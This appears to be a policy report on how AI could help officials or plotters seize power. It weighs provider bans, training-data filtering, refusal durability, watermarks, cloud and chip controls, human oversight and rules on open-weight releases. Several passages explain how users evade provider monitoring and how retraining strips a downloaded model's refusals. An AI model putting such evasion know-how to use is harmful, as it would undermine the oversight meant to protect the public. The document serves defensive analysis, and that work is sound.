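Prevention works best when an operation depends on a hosted model from day to day. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes malware called HONESTCUE that sends requests to Google's Gemini and runs the code it gets back. If Google cuts off its access, that function stops. Google's researchers think a single actor or small group was still testing HONESTCUE, so it may never have harmed anyone. The surveillance platform in Mali kept running after the ban because it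 didn't depend on a hosted model day to day.

A delay matters most when the plotters have a deadline. If a president wants to replace the election commission before a vote in May, losing an AI service in April could force him to wait for the next election or go ahead less prepared. If he plans to weaken the courts over ten years, a month's interruption is only a minor setback. Nobody has published figures on how long bans delay the people they affect.

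Even hosted services preserve less evidence for later investigations than people might expect. With ordinary 30-day retention, a provider would have had only the last month of a plan as long as President Yoon's, which took more than a year. Providers may keep flagged conversations longer, but unflagged ones will usually be gone by the time prosecutors ask for them. Tse and colleagues point out that a provider can add hidden marks to AI-generated text or images, but a private user can run a model without them, so an investigator may be unable to show that a forged recording was made with AI.

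All four kinds of protection therefore still work against small groups and careless officials, though not reliably. Provider safeguards may detect and delay a security agency in a poorer state while it builds a system, but they do little afterwards. Against military plotters who avoid hosted models, the only remaining protection is evidence found later on the plotters' own devices. Provider safeguards protect least against leaders who already have a closed model that no outsider monitors.

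### Does strict enforcement push people to private models?

Stricter enforcement could push some users to leave a monitored provider for a self-hosted model. Someone gains from leaving when the chance of being caught, multiplied by what they would lose, is greater than the cost of leaving. Suppose, as an invented figure, that leaving costs $100,000, including the inconvenience of a weaker model. A contractor who would lose a $300,000 contract should leave once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. An official who would lose only an account has no reason to leave even if a ban is certain. An officer who would lose his freedom may well leave when the chance is one in a hundred. Stricter enforcement would therefore mostly change the contractor's decision, because the official would stay anyway and the officer would probably already have left.

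There is little direct evidence. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its users moved to open-source models after its safeguards or bans got in their way. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that guardrails on cybercrime forums were an obstacle mainly for beginners, and that discussion had moved towards offline open models, which forum members described as weaker, slower and demanding on hardware. This discussion may overstate use, since talking about a model is much easier than running one. Some of the interest also probably came from better downloadable models and would have grown without any bans.

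More often, people seem to move first to another hosted account. The Kenyan tip concerned people who had come back, the maker of fake news in Bangladesh kept switching between Claude accounts, and the people behind A2Z went to a different company. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try again and has built detection for his methods. According to the study of cybercrime forums, criminals are slow to adopt new technology because they have no outside investors and nobody to protect their experiments from competitors or the police. A government department has a budget and can protect its own experiments, so it could adopt new technology faster.

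Encrypted phone networks used by criminals offer a comparison with a longer history. Police broke into EncroChat in 2020 and Sky ECC in 2021. Each time, many users moved to rival networks, where police could still reach them. Some chose ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running. A phone network is useless without other people on it, so users had to gather on another service with its own servers and administrators. Someone who moves to a private AI model doesn't need to join anything. The comparison suggests that people often wait until a service fails them before moving, but it gives much less reason to think investigators could follow them to a private model.

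If enforcement does push people off a provider's service, the provider might instead leave a suspicious account open to learn more, but the account would go on helping its user. The Chinese police programme came to light through an account that was still open after a refusal. Had Anthropic watched the consultant in Mali for another month, it would have understood the surveillance platform better, but its model would also have written more of the platform. Watching makes most sense when the user is getting little real help, such as editing of reports on work already done, and the provider has someone trustworthy to warn.

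A provider that is lenient with users so that it can keep monitoring them may gain less than it hopes, because many will leave anyway as downloadable models improve. If enforcement makes them leave six months earlier, the provider gives up six months in which it might have detected misuse, but it also keeps its stronger model from them for that time. For a difficult engineering project, denying them that access may matter more than the chance of detection.

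### What data would measure the effect

Providers could measure the probabilities in the exposure calculation. An outside team could work through an invented power grab in a fictional country, using ordinary accounts and without warning the provider's investigators. The test would show how many tasks the team completed before anyone noticed, and whether the checks tend to miss a whole project or only scattered requests. Repeating it with different parts of the work hidden from the provider would show which tasks matter most for detection. Providers could publish the detection rates but not the tasks.

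Published cases would be more useful if they all gave the date of the first relevant request, the date of the ban, what led investigators to the account, whether the user mentioned a private model, and whether the same people came back. Researchers could then work out how long detection takes and whether returns become rarer after a ban. Google Threat Intelligence Group could add cases that don't begin with a prompt, since its reports also draw on the work of Mandiant, the part of Google that helps organisations after break-ins.

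Two providers could also estimate how many groups they both miss. Suppose that, before sharing anything, one has identified 40 groups and the other 30, with 10 on both lists. The first provider has found a third of the second's groups. If it has also found a third of all groups, the total is 120. The two lists together contain 60 groups, so another 60 would be undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the same careless groups are easy for both providers to catch, and it leaves out groups that use only private models.

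Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. The company could check whether it found more misuse on those models than on older ones after the rule began, and how many customers left or switched to an older model because of it. Most of those who left would have had legitimate reasons, so the number of departures wouldn't show how many people were plotting to seize power.

Only evidence from outside the providers can show how many people never used a hosted model. Police and prosecutors already examine suspects' phones and computers. If they routinely recorded which AI models they found, and whether the suspect had previously used a hosted service, researchers could compare the share of suspects using private models before and after a major round of bans. The figures would be best for fraud and hacking, where there are many arrests. They would be weaker for coups, because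 failed coups are rare and after a successful one the plotters would control the computers.

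## What could detect or limit misuse of a model run privately?

The people who run a private model, and the officials who have to act on its output, are more likely to stop political misuse than safeguards built into the model or its hardware. Developers can keep some technical knowledge out of a model, but drafting decrees and sorting staff lists don't require it. Checks on chips and cloud customers can reveal large computing projects, but most of the office work in a power grab uses too little computing for these checks to detect. Human checks can stop more kinds of misuse, but a leader already in office controls several of them.

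### Removing knowledge before release

A developer can use data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training text so that the model never learns it. Removing the model's refusals then doesn't bring out that knowledge, because the weights don't contain it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering of training text on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained several terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. That was more than ten times the resistance of models whose developers had added protection after training.

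Two studies from 2026 improved on this, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

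In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a model's training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The increase was 20-fold at that size and threefold in a model with 113 million parameters, so the method may work even better in larger models.

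The absolute amounts are small, even though these multiples are large. The 2.09 million tokens are equal to about 16 novels, or 0.01% of the model's original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even 300 million tokens isn't much for someone who already has the computers and the skill. They think obtaining good text on a dangerous subject may be the harder part, since one research collection of fairly harmless material on biological threats, with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. A ministry could pay that, since it is less than half the price of one server.

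The tested models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the largest. Filtering does seem to work better as models get larger, and not only in language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially larger models, without hurting performance on other proteins. The paper still calls safeguarding open-weight models an unsolved problem. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so how a developer filters the data matters.

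### Why this doesn't work for office work

Filtering training data can remove a fact about how a particular virus spreads without much affecting the rest of the model, because relatively few documents contain it. Removing the ability to write a dismissal letter would mean filtering out the millions of ordinary letters, contracts and news reports it comes from, and the model then couldn't write letters for anyone.

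Training-data filters also sort text by subject, and a repressive task often has the same subject as a harmless one. A list of judges and their retirement dates is useful both to a pension office and to a president who wants to replace the supreme court, and the training data doesn't show which of them will use the model.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as willingness to go along with a harmful request. Models trained on text without toxic material have sometimes been easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. If they are right, removing books about dictators from the training data wouldn't make a model refuse to help a dictator, and might make it slower to recognise what it is being asked to do.

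Filtering has another weakness that matters more in politics than in biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when the user supplied it. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen may not have that information, but an interior ministry already has the personnel files and telephone records it wants sorted, and every useful model can read them.

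Filtering could still deny a plotter help with the most specialised parts of a plan, such as building a chemical weapon. Hacking is a harder case. Casper and colleagues don't know whether a developer can remove offensive skills without also removing those defenders use.

### Making refusals last

Refusals that survived retraining would be more useful against political misuse. A model like Kimi K3, which did well in Hall's test, would then keep refusing blunt requests on a ministry's own server.

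Nobody has reliably made an open-weight model resistant to hostile retraining. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand retraining on thousands of hostile examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams test them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. They called the protections for open-weight models "immature".

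Developers of open-weight models report few safeguards against misuse. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and one (gpt-oss) described testing the model after retraining it for harmful uses. None mentioned training the model to resist changes or ways to trace copies. Some companies may have done more than they reported.

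Even if refusals could not be removed, most of the problem would remain, because every model in Hall's first test almost always helped to repair or extend repressive software. A model that refused every task a repressive government might want would also refuse ordinary work for most tax offices.

### Marks that trace a text or a model

A watermark is a slight preference for certain words that readers don't notice but software can measure. Companies that host a model usually add it while the model writes, so someone running the model privately can leave it out. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead built the preference into the last layer of the model's weights. The detection software recognised at least 99% of the marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

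Retraining gradually weakens such watermarks. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the detection rate of a watermark designed to survive retraining fell to 70% after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, with 5% of unmarked texts wrongly flagged. The best rival methods fell to 48% and 23%.

A weakened mark can still be good evidence if investigators have many texts. Suppose a government publishes 200 letters from citizens who all support emergency rule. If one model wrote them and its watermark works as in OpenStamp, about 198 would test positive, compared with two if citizens wrote them. After 1,500 steps of retraining, at the OpenMarkX rates, the figures would be 74 and 10, still a clear difference. Results from real letters would be less clear, because short texts carry less of the mark and some honest citizens would have used the same model to polish their letters. Bakshi and colleagues also warn that their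 score for unmarked text varies with its source, so one ministry's writing style could produce many false positives at once.

The bigger difficulty is that a developer has to add the watermark before release and keep the unmarked original secret. Bakshi and colleagues say their method doesn't work for a model whose original weights are already public. Anyone who keeps a copy of one of today's unmarked models can go on producing unmarked text with it. The developer also keeps the means of detection, so a court in one country may have to ask a company in another for help. People can also forge watermarks, as Bengio and colleagues note, so government officials might put one in a genuine leaked memo and then dismiss the memo as machine-made.

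A fingerprint identifies a model rather than a text. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes one that testers can detect by questioning a suspect model and looking for a pattern across its answers. It identified the model in all 57 combinations of model and condition tried, including after retraining and compression, with no false positives among the unmarked models tested. Other kinds of fingerprint require access to the model's internal activity or weights, as *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

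Investigators can't query a privately run model until an inspector or the police reach the machine. By then they know who has it, and a fingerprint only identifies the public model it came from. That could help a court if a ministry claimed the machine held an ordinary translation tool when it held a model altered to remove its refusals. But every downloaded copy of a public model has the same fingerprint, so it can't link a suspicious text to a particular user.

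### Cloud companies and their customers

Tse and colleagues expect that once a model is released, customer checks and monitoring will move from the developer to the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them. A download site can ask people to identify themselves, but they point out that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

Cloud companies are in a stronger position because they control the machines they rent out. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. An identity check could stop a criminal using a false name, or a foreign security agency that the cloud company's government has banned. It wouldn't stop a customer that gives its real name and isn't banned, such as a justice ministry. Reports of training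 runs don't help much either, because the plotters would run a model that somebody else has trained.

Checking customers is also difficult. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time and switched both models off for all customers worldwide. This happened even though Anthropic had customers' accounts and payment records and a legal duty to know their nationality.

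Without reading any content, a cloud company can see who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long, how busy the chips are, and how much data goes in and out. It can often tell training from running a finished model, because training keeps many machines exchanging data for weeks. It may also guess that people are using the system if activity rises at nine in the morning and falls at six.

None of this shows what the work is for. The 50,000 personnel files in the earlier example contain about 250 million tokens, which at roughly four bytes each is one gigabyte, smaller than many film files. The most noticeable traffic would be the model download, which is more than a thousand times as large and looks the same for every customer. A cloud company could act on a court order or a tip from an employee, but it would rarely have its own reason to suspect a plot.

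### Chips and where they are

Export controls limit which countries and companies can buy the most advanced chips. They can slow the developers of open-weight models, as Z.ai's reported delays suggest, and they make it harder to build a very large data centre in a restricted country. They are much less able to keep someone from getting the eight chips in a single server, especially since older chips are available second-hand. Khawam argues that such controls work only at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

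Location checks could make chip smuggling easier to find. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip at most about 200 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a company in one country stops replying fast enough, it may have been moved to another country. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on advanced American chips sold abroad.

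A location check can reveal that a security agency is using smuggled chips, but it would not flag a ministry that keeps a legally bought server in its own building.

Casper and colleagues also discuss locking a model to approved hardware, which would let the developer decide where it runs. They think this could be useful in niche cases at best, and a model locked this way is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

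### Which deployments are large enough to notice?

The earlier estimate that a server with eight chips costs $500,000 and draws 20 kilowatts gives a rough idea of who would notice deployments of different sizes. The last column is a judgement.

| Servers | Agents working without a break | Purchase price | Power | Who outside the organisation could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $0.5 million | 20 kW | The supplier |
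| 12 | 1,200 | $6 million | 240 kW | The supplier, and auditors who ask what the machines are for |
| 100 | 10,000 | $50 million | 2 MW | Also builders, customs officials and the electricity company |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $500 million | 20 MW | Also journalists, foreign governments and analysts of satellite images |

Twelve servers could do a lot of harm. Suppose a security service wants a 500-token summary on each of 20 million adults every month, and the model has to read 5,000 tokens of records for each one. If reading a token takes half as much computing as writing one, as DeepSeek's prices for V4 Pro suggest, each summary takes as much computing as writing 3,000 tokens, and the whole job takes as much as writing 60 billion. A server that writes 2,000 tokens a second can write about 5.2 billion in 30 days, so the service would need 12 of them. A less skilled team that got a quarter of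 that speed would need fewer than 50.

Outsiders who aren't already looking for a deployment would probably not notice it until it had around 100 servers. Producing monthly files on the adults of a medium-sized country takes well under 100, and sorting officials or drafting decrees takes one. Satellite images and electricity records are therefore suited to finding secret training projects and very large surveillance systems, but are almost useless for finding the office work in a power grab.

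### People who can refuse or report

AI reduces the number of people who know about a plan, which makes each remaining person more important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who works on a list of disloyal officials has an independent 5% chance of telling someone outside. With 50 clerks, the chance that at least one tells someone is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With three engineers running a server instead, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

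To get back to 92%, each engineer would need a 57% chance of reporting. Better legal protection and a safe place to report could raise that chance above 5%, but probably not to 57%, and plotters would choose their engineers for loyalty. The calculation shows that a country loses a lot of protection if it keeps the reporting rules it had when the same work took 50 people.

Engineers can report misuse only if they recognize it, and someone who maintains a server may see only that it is busy. Training could teach administrators to recognize warning signs, such as instructions to switch off logging, to remove a model's refusals without a stated reason, or to load personal data that the office has no right to hold. They would also need somewhere outside their own ministry to report them.

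People who control data can also refuse, and a model can't easily replace them. In Mali, the surveillance platform's builder removed the warrant requirement, but a telephone operator could have kept it in force by demanding a court order before releasing any data. Staff at a bank or a population registry could do the same. Refusing may mean prison under a junta, though, so demanding a court order is more likely to work where courts can still protect the people who do it.

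Soldiers and police, whom no downloadable model can replace, remain the last people who can refuse.

### Auditors, courts and the press

An invoice doesn't show what a server does, but an auditor can ask which models are on it, who has administrator access and where the logs are. The logs come closest to showing what a provider would have seen. A law could require every AI system in government to send a copy of its logs to an independent audit office, which would need a court order to read them.

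The logs would be easy to store. If a hundred agents together write 63 billion tokens a year and read twice as many, the total of about 190 billion takes up less than 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The main objection is privacy, since the logs would contain citizens' records and confidential advice. A minister might also use a second machine to avoid the logging. That machine would still need data, so it makes sense to log requests to the personnel database and the telephone companies as well.

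Courts can order a ministry to hand over a machine and forbid officials to use an unlawful list, but somebody usually has to bring a case first. Courts also tend to work slowly, which is a serious weakness against an overnight coup and a smaller one against a government that dismantles its constitution over several years. A legislature can hold hearings, refuse to fund a system that nobody will explain, and set rules before the system is built. Its committees need technical staff, or a ministry can answer every question truthfully without telling them anything useful.

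Journalists work from documents and sources, so they don't need access to a model. They can learn of a surveillance product years before an AI company does, as happened with the brochure in the leaked Colombian files. Reporters who read public tenders may even find a system while it is still being bought.

### Fake accounts, whoever wrote the posts

Social networks can act against propaganda without knowing which model produced it. They look for accounts that share devices or phone numbers, post the same links within seconds of each other, or were created on the same afternoon. A private model can give a thousand fake people different writing styles, but each of them still needs an account and an internet connection, and someone has to make the accounts look like they belong to real people.

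Platforms are therefore one of the few controls with a good chance of limiting misuse of a privately run model. Their removals seem to have hurt the campaign against Takaichi more than ChatGPT's refusal did. Platforms have much less effect on messages in private chat groups, and none on state television.

Governments can also use platforms' enforcement against their critics, as the same Chinese programme reportedly tried to do by filing abuse reports in bulk. A platform that removes accounts quickly needs an equally quick way to restore those it removed by mistake.

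### When the plotter runs the control

| Control | Whom it can reach | Who could switch it off or misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Users of that model who lack specialist knowledge | An AI company's leaders, who can keep an unfiltered version |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Anyone whose texts or machines investigators can examine | A government that controls the investigators |
| Cloud customer checks | Small groups, private firms, foreign agencies | A government that controls the cloud company |
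| Export controls and location checks | States and firms in restricted countries | The leader of the exporting country |
| Engineers and officials | Every actor that needs staff | A leader who can replace them with loyal people |
| Audits of public purchases and logs | Ministries, security agencies, armed forces | A head of government who appoints the auditors |
| Courts and legislatures | Every actor within their jurisdiction | An incumbent who has packed or closed them |
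| Journalists | Every actor that leaves documents or talks | A government that can close newspapers |
| Social networks | Anyone who needs fake accounts | The network's owner, or a government that can pressure it |

Nearly all of these controls apply to small groups and private firms, which run none of them unless a firm owns a social network or a cloud company. The main checks on officers planning a coup are their colleagues and, if the coup fails, the courts. The leaders of an AI company own the model and sometimes the machines, so the checks on them have to come from their own engineers, the press and the state.

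The controls on that list are least effective against a head of government, because most of them come under the government's authority sooner or later. An independent auditor with a fixed term can expose a minister's secret list in the first year of a slow takeover, but may have lost the job by the fourth. Rules that require two institutions to agree before anyone can dismiss an auditor or switch off a log are useful mainly because people can see when they are broken.

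Once a leader has captured a state, the controls that still work are mostly held by foreign newspapers, social networks and exporters. Foreign governments run some of these controls and may use them for their own purposes, including against the captured state's opposition. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, it cut off every user, including any foreign newspapers and election offices that used them.

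## Would restricting open-weight models reduce the danger or add to it?

Restricting new open-weight models would do little about the office work in a power grab, because anyone can already download a model good enough for it. It could slow the spread of more dangerous abilities, such as hacking well-defended networks, to people who depend on downloaded models. But governments and AI companies would keep their better private systems, and they could gain more control over everyone else's access.

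### The argument for restriction

Supporters of restriction argue that governments should stop the release of models above some level of ability, because the last chance to control a model comes just before its developer publishes the weights. After that, nobody can undo the release, monitor a downloaded copy or cut off its user. The open letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies and groups have signed in support of open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Each stronger release therefore permanently increases what a private user can do. Someone who can only draft letters with last year's download may be able to run a long hacking operation with next year's.

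There is evidence that people misuse the models already released. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike found in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

The conclusion also needs two premises that are harder to defend. The first is that plotters couldn't get an equivalent model some other way. An opinion article at Tech Policy Press argues that a ban would work better than critics assume, because people get dangerous models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud machines, and American law can reach both. It compares this to gun control, which it says reduces harm even though some criminals ignore it. The argument is good for small groups, but a ministry can get a model from an ally or from a company in its own country.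 At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fits on a portable hard drive. An American ban on publishing weights would also affect few of the strongest open models. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, the Stanford scholar Graham Webster wrote in July that Chinese developers supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models.

The other premise is that the withheld ability would matter for taking power. An improved ability to sort staff lists wouldn't matter, because models that people can already download do this well enough. The ability to plan and run a long cyber operation without supervision might. The premise would be strongest for models that could control armed robots, because publishing one would give obedient fighters to any faction that could buy the robots.

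### The argument against restriction

Opponents of restriction point out that limits on publishing weights don't affect existing private systems, such as a closed model on a military network or an unreleased one inside an AI company. Dario Amodei makes a similar point in a July 2026 post for Anthropic, although he isn't defending open weights. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security, for use in drones, surveillance and repression.

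A restriction would therefore mainly affect people with no other private access, including small states, opposition parties and newspapers. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models are about 8 points behind the best closed models, which gain about 15 points a year. If every developer stopped publishing weights for two years, the gap would grow at that rate to 8 + 2 × 15 = 38 points, almost five times as large. A newspaper could still use a current hosted model, but only if the provider and its government allowed it.

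Restricting open-weight models gives a few companies and governments control over who may use good AI. The signatories of the Microsoft letter warn that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a few providers in control of critical technology. They are mainly concerned with competition and security, but the same control would help a government trying to weaken its opponents. People who already have the weights don't need anyone's permission to use them, so opponents of restriction see open models as a check on concentrated power.

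Open models are a good check on a government only if they help its opponents at least as much as its security services, and there is little evidence that they do. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that open-weight models aren't a cure-all for democratisation or accountability. In the documented cases, local models help an intelligence service in Mali and a police programme in China. None of those cases shows a downloaded model helping to stop a power grab, but threat reports wouldn't cover a newspaper's lawful use of one.

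Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where attackers might turn a virus into a weapon quickly but a defence would take years. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips people need to run open ones, and Microsoft rents out computing power. A second article at Tech Policy Press cites an estimate by Mozilla, which also signed the letter, that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue.

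| Premise | Who relies on it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall, monitor or cut off a downloaded copy | Supporters of restriction | Both sides accept it |
| Future downloads would add abilities that matter for taking power | Supporters | Likely for hacking and long unsupervised tasks, weak for office work |
| Plotters couldn't get an equivalent model elsewhere | Supporters | Plausible for small groups, doubtful for states, false for leaders of AI companies |
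| Governments and AI companies would keep private systems | Opponents | Well documented |
| Those who control access might abuse that control | Opponents | The US government showed in 2026 how quickly it can take control, but nothing shows that it did so to seize power |
| Open models help a government's opponents at least as much as its security services | Opponents | Nobody has measured it, and it probably varies by country |

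### How Washington controlled access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried something close to licensing, but for closed models. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release. Ten days later, a Commerce Department order on foreign access led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 returned a few days later.

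OpenAI faced a milder version at the same time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Around 20 organisations got access, and OpenAI didn't name them. According to the newsletter item *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it didn't want government-controlled access to become normal. The administration lifted the limits by 8 July, after government testing.

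For several weeks, federal officials decided who could use the newest models from two of the leading American companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, described a licensing regime with opaque rules that officials seemed to make up as they went. The stated reason was security, and there is no sign that anyone used the approvals to reward political friends. But a government that wanted to do that would need little more than the powers officials used in June. The companies may also find it hard to refuse a government they have close financial ties with. Kahn reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake.

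The episode also made open models more attractive. Kahn found that many more American businesses were talking about open models afterwards, and that European customers had begun to doubt whether they could rely on American models for essential work. Strict control of closed models can therefore push ordinary customers to models that no provider monitors, much as account bans may push some misusers to those models.

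### Washington and Chinese open models

Kimi K3's release in July alarmed American companies because it came close to the best American models. Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. According to PPC Land (2026), 77 organisations published a letter on 24 July defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it, but Anthropic did not.

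Three days later Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He argued that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping misuse. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Brookings, a think tank, separately argued that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

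In August the White House chose a much narrower test, a voluntary framework under which only makers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities would submit them for testing before release (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The exemption protects smaller developers from delay, but open-weight models, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

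The US government has since restricted its own use of Chinese models without banning them generally. An order that became public in October keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published the results of a seven-month investigation. They want to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

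The committees are mainly worried about American dependence on China. A ban on DeepSeek in federal offices might protect American data, but it wouldn't affect a foreign intelligence service or an American plotter with an American model. Other parts of the policy would increase the supply of open models. The committees propose a national initiative to give American developers public computing power and lawful access to leading closed models for training. Congress has also been considering a bill to promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts succeed, private users everywhere will have better models to download.

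### China's draft controls

China supplies most of the strongest open-weight models, so its rules matter more for what people can download. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. Developers would need a licence to export a large model's weights and other core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

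- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It is among the world's top ten on a recognised ranking.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compared these tests with real models. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters. The ranking test could catch many more, because the draft names no ranking body and counts rankings for training efficiency or volume of use as well as ability. Developers could avoid the parameter test by building slightly smaller models.

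The draft leaves several ways around it. It doesn't cover weights that are already public, so anyone who has Kimi K3 can keep it, and developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministry has promised immediate clearance on filing for open-source technology, though an analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) said it was unclear what that would mean in practice. The controls also wouldn't cover access through a website or API. If licences for weights became hard to get, foreign users would have to send their requests to Chinese providers, which could monitor them and might have to answer to Beijing.

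The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries have not announced final rules, but one part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must now register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences for foreigners to use model weights. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that registration is separate from a licence and doesn't mean that the draft restrictions apply yet. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled.

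Some developers have already changed what they publish. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. The registration rule evidently didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro 19 days after the announcement. Commercial motives may partly explain these changes, since Alibaba had also kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

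None of these steps limits Chinese officials. Export controls apply to technology that leaves the country, so a police unit in China can use whatever Chinese companies supply. If Beijing enforced the rules strictly, foreigners would lose access to models that the Chinese state could still use in private, which is the outcome opponents of restriction fear.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't ban open weights. It excuses developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from most of its documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The largest Chinese models took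 about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is twice the European threshold but far below China's own.

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That would work for a hosted service, but for published weights it could only stop further downloads from official sources.

The Act's rules on use may matter more here. For example, it prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, whichever model is used and wherever it runs. A ministry that ran such a system on its own server would still be breaking the law, and a court could order it to stop. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government planning to entrench itself could try to use that exception.

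### Options between a ban and free release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) and similar proposals try to avoid a choice between open release and restriction. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and it proposes tiers in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The main options in such a system would be staged release, delay, thresholds, and rules for companies that host or distribute models.

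In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected users, looks for problems, and publishes the weights later. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. This approach works against hacking because the organisations can repair the weaknesses. It does much less against political misuse, because no comparable repair would stop a model from sorting a civil service's personnel files. The first stage also gives power to whoever chooses the first users, as the GPT-5.6 approvals showed.

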